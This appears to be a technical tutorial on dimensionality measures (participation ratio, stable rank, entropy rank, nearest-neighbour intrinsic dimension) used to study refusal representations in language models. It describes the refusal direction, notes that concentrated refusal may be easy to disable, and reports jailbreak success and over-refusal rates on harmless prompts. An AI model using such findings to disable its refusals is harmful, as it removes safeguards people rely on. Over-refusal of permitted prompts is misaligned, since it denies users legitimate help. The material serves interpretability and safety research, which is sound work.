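# Intrinsic dimension and participation ratio as measures of refusal representations in language models

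## Refusal inside a language model and three meanings of dimension

Participation ratio and intrinsic dimension both count how many directions a set of data points spreads over. Researchers apply them to the vectors that a language model computes while it processes a prompt. One use is to study refusal, when a chat model declines a request, such as one for help with a weapon. Here researchers want to know whether the internal patterns behind a refusal lie along a few directions or many.

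A concentrated refusal mechanism is easier to study because a researcher can follow one direction instead of hundreds. It may also be easier to disable, which is why *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) says that safety training should, among other things, spread refusal beyond a few fragile components.

In this literature, "dimension" refers to at least three different quantities, so two papers that report different ones can seem to contradict each other even when both are right.

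### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that, in simplified form,

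$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)},$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the token's vector at the start of layer $l$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. Whatever layer 3 adds is still there for layer 20 to use, unless a layer in between subtracts it. The formula leaves out some machinery, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the omissions: among them are the normalisation of the vector and the non-linear steps inside attention and the MLP.

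From here on, "activation" means the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues put the range at hundreds of coordinates for small models and tens of thousands for large ones.

Individual coordinates have no special status in principle, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore study directions, which can be any combination of coordinates, and prefer measures that don't change under rotation.

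### How developers train a model to refuse

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. The model learns to refuse mostly in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and adjust the weights to make the example answers more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

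*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the supervised stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used 2.1 million examples and the DPO stage used 150,000 pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset about when not to comply, supplied 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version at successive training stages on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. In the instruction-following branch, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, lowering the rate to 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%.

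Refusal also depends on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in three ways: with plain supervised examples, with examples that include written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and with a preference method called ORPO. Before training, 65.5% of the harmful prompts in their StrongREJECT test succeeded. This fell to 34.3% with plain supervised examples, 6.7% with written reasoning and 1.2% with ORPO. All three versions also refused more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The base model refused 6.0% of these, and the plain supervised version refused 59.6%.

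Refusal need not be all or nothing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that a binary choice between complying and refusing makes a model brittle. Its example is a technical question that OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the wording was neutral but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so that a safe partial answer can do well. The measurements that follow presuppose two clear groups of prompts, so they suit a model that gives many graded answers less well.

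### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, started from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They ran each through a chat model and recorded the activation at a given layer, at one of the tokens that the chat format places after the user's instruction. By that point the model has processed the whole request and has not yet begun its reply. Then they averaged within each group and subtracted:

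$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This difference of means is the refusal direction. The prompts in each group vary in topic, length and phrasing. Averaging cancels much of that variation, but any consistent difference between the groups remains after the subtraction. The length of the vector $r$ is the distance between the two means. Each combination of layer and position gives its own $r$, and the researchers used held-out prompts to choose one per model. The chosen vectors controlled refusal in 13 open chat models.

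The consistent differences between the groups may reflect more than refusal, though, because harmful prompts are harmful as well as refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful prompts that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these prompts mostly grouped by harmfulness, while at the last token of the chat format they grouped by whether the model refused. Taking activations from a position only a few tokens away can therefore change what the difference of means measures.

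Other researchers compute the refusal direction from different groups of examples. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sorts examples by whether the model refused, and in one variant averages over the model's entire written reasoning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of several sets of prompts that call for non-compliance. Training also affects the direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that each of their three training methods moved it away from the base model's direction and from those produced by the other two methods. Each refusal direction is specific to a model, layer, token position and pair of prompt sets.

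Averaging also discards the variation between individual cases. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) keep this variation in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one, subtract the harmless prompt's activations from the harmful prompt's, and stack the differences as the rows of a contrast matrix. Their 200 pairs give a matrix with 200 rows and, for Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 columns. The mean of the rows is again the refusal direction, but the matrix also preserves how the rows differ from one another.

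### Covariance, eigenvalues and singular values

Imagine activations with only two coordinates, so that each prompt is a dot on a sheet of paper, and suppose the dots form a long narrow cloud tilted at 45 degrees. The variance along the horizontal axis is 5 and the variance along the vertical axis is also 5. Those two numbers would fit a round cloud equally well. What they miss is that dots far to the right also tend to lie high up, and the covariance, here 4, records exactly that. The covariance matrix collects all of it:

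$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we turn the ruler to lie along the cloud, the variance in that direction is 9, and the variance across the cloud is 1. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the two directions are its eigenvectors, also called principal components. The long direction holds 90% of the total variance. Rotating the paper would change the entries of the matrix but not its eigenvalues.

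With 4,096 coordinates there are 4,096 such eigenvalues, some of which may be zero. The spectrum is the list of these eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The cloud is shaped like a needle or a pancake if a few eigenvalues are large and the many others are tiny, and is closer to a ball if they are all roughly equal. Participation ratio and related measures each reduce the spectrum to one number.

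Singular values describe how much a matrix stretches vectors. In two dimensions, a matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. If we subtract the average row from every row of a data matrix with $n$ rows, the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the result give the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix through $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / n$ (some authors divide by $n-1$).

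Centring a contrast matrix, which means subtracting the average row from every row, removes the refusal direction, because the average row is that direction. For example, suppose each difference has two coordinates and equals (10, 0) plus scatter with variance 1 in each coordinate. Without centring, the squared singular values divided by $n$ are about 101 and 1, and the data look one-dimensional. With centring, both values are 1, and the data look fully two-dimensional. Wang and colleagues use both versions, but only the uncentred one includes what the prompts have in common.

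Singular values can also measure how training changes a model's activations. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests, which cut its average harmfulness score from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to the activations after it, subtracted the identity map, and examined the singular values of the result. This spectrum does not measure the spread of the activations themselves or the change in the weights.

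### Three questions under one word

The covariance spectrum shows how widely activations vary, and the results for ordinary text differ greatly. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components covered between 40% and 90% of the variability in six models, after scaling every activation to the same length. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that 723 of 3,584 directions were needed to hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, but only two in GPT-2. Such low counts often have a mundane cause, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links them to a few coordinates with huge values. These values are around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama 3 8B reach only 30 to 40.

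Wang and colleagues define the **steering dimension** of a behaviour such as refusal as the smallest number of directions with which an intervention reliably induces and suppresses it, where further directions add little. Researchers can't calculate this number from a spectrum. They have to intervene on the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

A weight update is the matrix after training minus the matrix before. Its rank, the number of non-zero singular values, is the number of directions it uses. Training can change all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and still use a single direction, if all the rows of the update are multiples of one another. Quemy mentions a related quantity, the intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning objective, which concerns how few adjustable numbers training needs. Despite its name, it measures neither the spread of the activations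 nor the rank of the update.

An artificial model shows how much the three answers can differ. Its activations have 501 coordinates. Coordinate 1 is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The other 500 carry features such as topic, language and length, each with variance 4 and independent of the rest. Later layers produce a refusal whenever coordinate 1 is positive. If half the prompts are harmful, the covariance matrix has 500 eigenvalues of 4 and one eigenvalue of 1, so the activations vary in 501 directions, and the one that determines refusal accounts for 0.05% of the variance. A researcher who kept the 500 largest principal components would retain 99.95% of the variance but lose the coordinate that determines refusal. The steering dimension is still 1, and with enough prompts the difference of means recovers the refusal direction, because the other coordinates average out.

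Suppose also that the model learned to refuse by learning to detect ten kinds of harmful request. Each kind has its own hidden unit, fed by its own independent pattern of weights, and a later layer already combined those units into coordinate 1. The update to the early weight matrix then has rank 10. The same model therefore has dimension 501, 1 or 10, depending on which meaning of dimension is used.

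Quemy's experiments on GPT-2 suggest that the gap between variance and effect is not limited to the toy example. He pushed final-layer activations by equal distances in different directions and measured how far the predicted distribution over next tokens moved, in nats, a unit of information. The eight directions with the most variance moved it by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their influence on the output. GPT-2 is a base model and the test concerned next-token prediction, so these figures have no direct bearing on refusal. The mismatch can also run the opposite way from the toy example, since two directions hold 90% of GPT-2's variance, but keeping its predictions close to intact takes about 83% of the full width.

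## Participation ratio and other measures computed from the spectrum

The rank summarizes a spectrum of 4,096 eigenvalues as one number, the count of those above zero, but it is nearly useless on real data. A little noise makes zero eigenvalues slightly positive, and each positive eigenvalue adds one to the rank, whether its direction has most of the variance or a billionth of it.

Participation ratio, stable rank, entropy effective rank and variance-threshold rank are softer counts. All four depend on how the variance divides among the principal components, and not on how much variance there is. Write

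$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

for the share of the variance along component $i$, so that the shares sum to 1. For a weight update, which is a matrix and not a cloud of points, the squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$ take the place of the eigenvalues.

### Participation ratio

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

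The long narrow cloud with variances 9 and 1 has a participation ratio of $10^2/(81+1)$, or about 1.22, so its effective dimension is not much more than one even though it spans two dimensions.

The limits follow from the formula. If one eigenvalue equals $c$ and the rest are zero, the ratio is $c^2/c^2 = 1$. If $d$ eigenvalues all equal $c$, it is $(dc)^2/(dc^2) = d$. For everything in between, let $\mu$ be the average of the $d$ eigenvalues and $s^2$ their variance around that average. Their sum is then $d\mu$, the sum of their squares is $d(\mu^2 + s^2)$, and

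$$\text{PR} = \frac{d}{1 + s^2/\mu^2}.$$

*Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper on conscious experience that uses the participation ratio, interprets it as the rank with a penalty for uneven eigenvalues. The ratio reaches $d$ only when all the eigenvalues are equal. It can't fall below 1, because the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is never less than the sum of their squares.

Unlike the rank, the participation ratio barely changes when a direction with almost no variance is added. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show this with $D$ equal eigenvalues of size $c$ and one extra eigenvalue $\epsilon$ close to zero. The extra eigenvalue raises the rank from $D$ to $D+1$ but increases the participation ratio by only about $2\epsilon/c$.

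The participation ratio also has a probabilistic interpretation. If we draw two units of variance at random, the probability that both lie along the same principal component is $\sum_i p_i^2$. With $d$ equal components that probability would be $1/d$, so the participation ratio is the number of equal components that would give the same probability. Ecologists use the same calculation to convert an uneven mix of species into an effective number of species.

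Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, defines this whole class of measures by the equivalent number of equal components and warns against reading that number as a description of the data's actual shape. One of his examples is a three-dimensional ellipsoid, stretched along one axis and squashed along the other two, whose effective dimensionality on an entropy-based index is exactly 2 even though it looks nothing like a flat disc. A participation ratio of 4 for refusal activations would likewise mean that their variance is as concentrated as if it were spread equally over four directions, which does not imply that anyone could find four refusal directions.

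The ratio can be computed from the entries of the covariance matrix $C$ without finding its eigenvalues. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of $C$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the sum of their squares is the trace of $C^2$, which equals the sum of the squared entries of $C$ because $C$ is symmetric. For the matrix with 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it, that gives $10^2/(25+16+16+25) = 100/82$ again. Chun and colleagues base their correction for small samples on this form, since averages over matrix entries are easier to correct than eigenvalues.

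The participation ratio comes from physics, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Bell and Dean (1970). Its reciprocal, the inverse participation ratio, became the standard test for Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material traps a wave in a small region instead of letting it spread. In this setting, the shares are the fractions of the wave at each site, so a wave trapped at one site has a participation ratio of 1 and a wave spread evenly over $N$ sites has a ratio of $N$. Neuroscientists later replaced the sites with covariance eigenvalues to describe how many directions the joint activity of a population of neurons uses. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) treats the ratio as a measure for both a network's activity and the connections between its units.

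Machine learning papers now use the participation ratio for quite different purposes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies it to transformers whose vectors have 768 coordinates. In the training runs that converged, the ratio averaged between 98 and 107 over the first five layers. In two of the runs that the paper excluded, it had collapsed to 2.2 and 1.1 at layer 1. *BenchScope* (2026) applies the ratio to tables of AI benchmark scores to estimate how many separate abilities a set of tests measures. It also notes that the ratio can't exceed the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, so a table with three rows has a ratio of at most 3 however many columns it has.

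### Stable rank, entropy effective rank and variance-threshold rank

Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}.$$

The stable rank is the reciprocal of the top component's share of the total, and it depends on nothing else in the spectrum. A stable rank of 4 means that the strongest direction holds a quarter of the total. According to *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), it is called stable because a small perturbation of the matrix barely changes its value, whereas the ordinary rank can jump.

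Stable rank and participation ratio constrain each other tightly. No share exceeds $p_1$, so $\sum_i p_i^2$ is at most $p_1$, and it is at least $p_1^2$ because that is one of its terms. Taking reciprocals gives

$$\text{stable rank} \le \text{PR} \le (\text{stable rank})^2.$$

If the stable rank is 1.5, the participation ratio can't be above 2.25, no matter how many weak directions there are.

Entropy effective rank has no such ceiling. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a list of probabilities is, and the measure is its exponential. Computed on eigenvalue shares, it is

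$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced the quantity for signal processing, where engineers often want to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. The ordinary rank is an integer, so an optimisation method has no slope to follow. Their version uses shares of the singular values, $\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and the result differs greatly from one based on shares of the eigenvalues. Like the participation ratio, it runs from 1, when only one singular value is non-zero, up to the rank, when all the non-zero ones are equal. Their worked example has four variables in a ring, each with correlation $\rho$ with its neighbours. At $\rho = 0$ the effective rank is 4. By their formula it falls to about 3.1 at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$, while the ordinary rank stays at 4.

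Roy and Vetterli use a result by Campbell on coding random signals to give the entropy a concrete meaning. If we take $R$ independent points from a cloud with $M$ principal components and pick one component for each point, there are $M^R$ possible combinations, each with a variance equal to the product of the eigenvalues picked. When $R$ is large, nearly all the variance lies in a small fraction of these combinations, whose number is roughly the effective rank to the power $R$. On this account, the effective rank is the average number of components per point needed to keep nearly all the variance.

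Variance-threshold rank is the most literal of the four. It is the smallest number of components that together hold a chosen share $\theta$ of the variance:

$$k_\theta = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge \theta\Big\}.$$

Quemy's direction counts for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 are of this type, with $\theta$ at 90%. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the choice of $\theta$. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses it as the main measure but calls any choice of threshold arbitrary, so it also reports entropy effective rank and stable rank. Del Giudice also criticizes the customary 80% and 90% cut-offs.

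### One spectrum worked through

A cloud with one eigenvalue of 100 and one hundred eigenvalues of 1 has a total variance of 200. Half of that variance lies along a single direction, and the other half is spread evenly over a hundred directions, each with 0.5% of the total. A spectrum like this could arise if harmful and harmless prompts differed strongly along one direction and also varied in a hundred unrelated ways.

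If a covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and 100 eigenvalues of 1, its stable rank is $200/100 = 2$. Its participation ratio is $200^2/(100^2 + 100 \times 1^2) = 40{,}000/10{,}100$, or about 3.96. This is close to the upper limit of 4, because the participation ratio cannot exceed the square of the stable rank.

When the entropy is computed from eigenvalue shares, the strong direction contributes $0.5\log 2$ and the hundred weak ones together contribute $0.5\log 200$. The sum is $\log 20$, so the effective rank is 20. Roy and Vetterli's formula, applied to the data matrix, uses singular values instead. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues up to a common factor, so the strong direction's singular value is 10 times that of each weak one. Its share falls from 50% to 10/110, or about 9%, and the effective rank rises to about 89.

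Reaching 90% of the variance takes 180 of the 200 units. The strong direction accounts for 100 and 80 weak ones account for the rest, so the variance-threshold rank is 81. The rank would be 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 51%, and 91 at 95%.

If the weak half of the variance is split more finely, into a thousand directions with variance 0.1 each, the total is still 200 and the strong direction still has half of it.

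| Measure | 100 weak directions | 1,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 101 | 1,001 |
| Entropy effective rank, singular-value shares | 89 | 928 |
| Variance-threshold rank, 90% | 81 | 801 |
| Entropy effective rank, eigenvalue shares | 20 | 63 |
| Participation ratio | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 2 |

The measures at the top of the table grow about tenfold, while those at the bottom hardly change. Two papers could report 928 and 2 for the same activations, and a reader might well conclude that the first had found a diffuse mechanism and the second a concentrated one.

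The example also breaks a rule of thumb. Chun and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues (2017) that if the participation ratio is $k$, the top $k$ components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. Here the top four explain 51.5%, because the rule suits spectra that decay fairly quickly and this one has a strong direction above a long flat tail.

Disagreements of this size occur in real data too. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 language models to write metaphors on twelve topics and turned the answers into vectors. Between 60 and 110 components were needed to hold 90% of the variance, depending on the topic, but the average participation ratio of the pooled answers to the same plain prompt was 13.8. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports several measures for the weight-update matrices of one fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. As a share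 of the maximum possible rank, the averages were 82% for entropy effective rank on singular values, 54% for the 90% variance threshold, 38% for participation ratio and 10% for stable rank. Such figures mean little until they are compared with those for a random matrix of the same shape.

### The Rényi family

Three of these measures are cases of one formula. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's entropy by adding an adjustable order $\alpha$. The exponential of his entropy is the Rényi effective rank,

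$$R_\alpha = \left(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Raising the shares to a power changes their relative weight. In the worked example, the strong direction has 100 times the share of a weak one. Its term in the sum is 10,000 times as large at order 2, but only 10 times as large at order 1/2.

At $\alpha = 0$, every non-zero share counts as 1, so the formula gives the ordinary rank. At $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is undefined, but the limit is the entropy effective rank on eigenvalue shares. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, the participation ratio. As $\alpha$ tends to infinity, the largest share dominates the sum, which behaves like $p_1^\alpha$. The exponent on $p_1$ in the full formula is then $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which tends to $-1$, so the result is $1/p_1$, the stable rank. The worked spectrum has an effective rank of 101 at order 0, 20 at order 1, 3.96 at order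 2 and 2 at order infinity.

Variance-threshold rank falls outside the family, and so does the entropy version based on singular values, though both are close relatives.

The values never increase as the order rises. This is a theorem that holds for any spectrum, so a stable rank below the participation ratio is not an empirical finding. Altaf makes this point and adds that the informative quantity is how far each measure lies below its value for noise. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, compare measures of different orders. They call the order 1 measure the soft rank and the order 2 measure the hard rank, and use the difference of their logarithms as a sign of concentration. The difference is zero when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. For the worked spectrum it is $\log(20/3.96)$, about 1.6.

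Their experiments show how much the result can depend on the order. They trained small language models with MLP layers of different widths, using different optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes), and measured how the effective rank of the activations inside those layers grew with width. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, the order-1 rank grew as the width to the power 0.66 and the order-2 rank as the width to the power 0.29, so doubling the width raised the first by about 58% and the second by only 22%. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the order-2 exponent was 0.82, so doubling the width raised the order-2 rank by about 77%. The directions added under AdamW were mostly weak, so the extra width looks much less useful at order 2 than at order 1.

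### Which measure suits which question

Stable rank suits questions about a single direction because it is the reciprocal of the top direction's share of the variance. That makes it the natural spectral measure to pair with Arditi and colleagues' claim, which is about one direction per model. It is also the safest choice when the tail of the spectrum may be mostly noise or rounding error. However, it can't distinguish two equal directions from one strong direction and a hundred weak ones whose combined variance equals the strong one's, since both give 2.

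Participation ratio is a reasonable default for activations. It uses every eigenvalue but gives weak ones little weight, and decades of neuroscience results are available for comparison. Its small-sample bias is known and has a published correction. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls it more "democratic" than stable rank, which is fair, although each direction adds its squared variance to the denominator. In the worked spectrum, the hundred weak directions hold half the variance but supply only 1% of the denominator.

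Entropy effective rank suits cases where many weak directions may matter. If refusal depended on dozens of small features, one for each type of harmful request, the participation ratio could miss most of them, and entropy effective rank would capture them more fully. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the two measures tend to move in the same direction but can diverge when the spectrum has a heavy tail. However, entropy effective rank is just as sensitive to noise, so a high value from a few hundred prompts is weak evidence.

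Variance-threshold rank is useful for deciding how many components to keep when a later step must preserve a set share of the variance, such as 95%. A small change in the tail of the spectrum can change this rank by hundreds, so I would not use it to compare two models or two layers unless the comparison came out the same at several thresholds.

None of the four measures shows how large the variation is. In the metaphor experiment, answers about time clustered tightly, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river. "Time" was the least diverse of the twelve topics by total variance within each model, but among the most diverse by effective rank and participation ratio, because the little variation that remained was spread over many directions. Harmful prompts whose activations were close together could have a high participation ratio for the same reason, so total variance should be reported alongside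 it.

The measures don't add up across groups either. Suppose requests about weapons vary along one direction with variance 9, and requests about fraud vary along a perpendicular direction with variance 1. Each group has a participation ratio of 1. If the groups have the same mean, pooling equal numbers from each gives eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5 and a participation ratio of 1.22, not 2. The group with more variance dominates the pooled figure, so a researcher who wants to know whether requests about different harms vary along different directions also has to measure each group separately.

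Choosing a better order also does not remove the mismatch between variance and effect. In the artificial model with 501 coordinates, the entropy rank on eigenvalue shares, the participation ratio and the stable rank are all about 500, although the steering dimension is 1.

### "Effective rank" and other naming traps

Papers use the term "effective rank" for at least three of these quantities. Roy and Vetterli use it for the exponential of an entropy, as does Altaf. *Differential Functionalism* defines it as the participation ratio. In *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, the primary "effective rank" is the variance-threshold rank, and the other measures appear under the same heading. The effective rank of the worked spectrum is 20 or 89 as the exponential of an entropy, 3.96 as the participation ratio and 81 as the variance-threshold rank. In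 research on refusal, the text of *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes a rise in "effective rank", but its figures plot stable rank, which would be a fourth meaning.

The entropy measure has two values because Roy and Vetterli's definition applies to any matrix. The shares come from singular values when the definition is applied to the data matrix, and from variances when it is applied to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. Both uses follow the original paper exactly, and one of its examples is a covariance matrix. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the same definition and use eigenvalue shares.

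Participation ratio has a similar split. The usual version for a data matrix or a weight matrix uses squared singular values. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, analyse a matrix fitted by regression and give the formula as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

with the singular values themselves. On the worked spectrum this comes to $110^2/200 = 60.5$ instead of 3.96. The discrepancy has a tidy explanation. Since $\sigma_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, the unsquared formula is the Rényi effective rank of order 1/2. It belongs to the same family, but it sits on the other side of the entropy, where weak directions count for more than their share of the variance.

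This also shows how the entropy versions compare. The entropy rank of any set of shares is at least its participation ratio, so the version based on singular values is at least the order-1/2 rank, which is at least the order-1 rank on eigenvalue shares. For the worked spectrum, these three values are 89, 60.5 and 20. *MLoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with low-rank updates, states that entropy effective rank and the participation ratio of squared singular values are different quantities, and proves inequalities between them. Few papers state this difference. When a paper reports an effective rank without a formula, the reader can't compare it with other figures before finding out which matrix it describes, whether the mean was subtracted, and whether the singular values were squared.

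## Intrinsic dimension estimated from distances between neighbours

Measures computed from the spectrum count straight directions, so they overstate the dimension of data that lie along a curve. If activations formed a circle, their participation ratio would be 2 because a circle spans two axes, but their intrinsic dimension would be 1 because the angle alone locates any point on it. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), a study of transformers trained on proteins and images, describes intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a data point with almost no loss of information.

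The gap between the two numbers can be enormous. Consider points with 100 coordinates,

$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t),$$

where $t$ is a random angle between 0 and $2\pi$. Every coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues are equal. The participation ratio is 100, and so are the stable rank and the entropy effective rank. Yet the points lie on a single closed curve, and $t$ alone locates each one. The curve keeps bending into new axes, and a linear measure counts each of them as a separate direction.

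A small enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, and a small enough patch of a curved sheet is nearly flat. Neighbour-based estimators therefore use only the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours.

### The TwoNN estimator

The most common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) take the ratio $r_2/r_1$ in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*.

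The ratio depends on the dimension because of how volume grows. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the volume within distance $r$ of a point is proportional to $r^d$. Suppose the points are about equally dense everywhere out to the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. For the ratio to exceed some value $\mu$, the first neighbour has to fall inside a smaller ball of radius $r_2/\mu$, which has a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume. Hence

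$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}.$$

In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, about one point in a thousand does. The formula does not include the density, so the data can be crowded in some regions and sparse in others, provided the density changes little within each small neighbourhood.

If $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios that are at most $\mu$, taking logarithms gives $-\log(1-F(\mu)) = d\log\mu$, which is a straight line in $\log\mu$ through the origin with slope $d$. Facco and colleagues sort the $N$ observed ratios, use $i/N$ as the value of $F$ for the $i$-th smallest, and fit the line. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme values can badly distort the slope.

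Another way to get $d$ is to choose the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting formula for $n$ points:

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five prompts have ratios of 1.10, 1.25, 1.05, 1.40 and 1.15. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.223, 0.049, 0.336 and 0.140, which add up to 0.843. The estimate is $5/0.843$, or about 5.9.

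After dropping the largest ratio, for which $F = 1$ and the logarithm is undefined, fitting a line to the rest gives 6.8. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut that sets $F$ to one half, so $d = \log 2/\log\mu$, which gives 5.0 for the median ratio of 1.15. The three estimates differ because five ratios are far too few. The standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is roughly $d/\sqrt{n}$, or 2.7 here. With 200 prompts it would be about 7% of the estimate, if the assumptions held exactly and the ratios were independent.

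The method can be very accurate on artificial data. Facco and colleagues placed 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and estimated its dimension as 2.01. Their estimate for a 14-dimensional cube was 13.91. The method was less accurate for a heavy-tailed cloud in 20 dimensions, where the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that treat small neighbourhoods as flat.

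### The Levina–Bickel estimator

TwoNN builds on an older method that uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate the dimension around a point from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

With $k = 2$ the sum has one term and the estimate is $1/\log\mu$. The estimate varies less with more neighbours, and its standard deviation at a single point is about $d/\sqrt{k-3}$, or roughly a quarter of $d$ when $k = 20$. But a larger neighbourhood also includes more of the surface's curvature and more variation in density. Levina and Bickel average the estimates over $k$ from 10 to 20 and over all the points.

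The averaging method matters when $k$ is small. For the five ratios above, the individual estimates $1/\log\mu$ are 10.5, 4.5, 20.5, 3.0 and 7.2, with a mean of 9.1. Averaging the logarithms before inverting gives 5.9 again. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses this pooled version to study the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into separate features.

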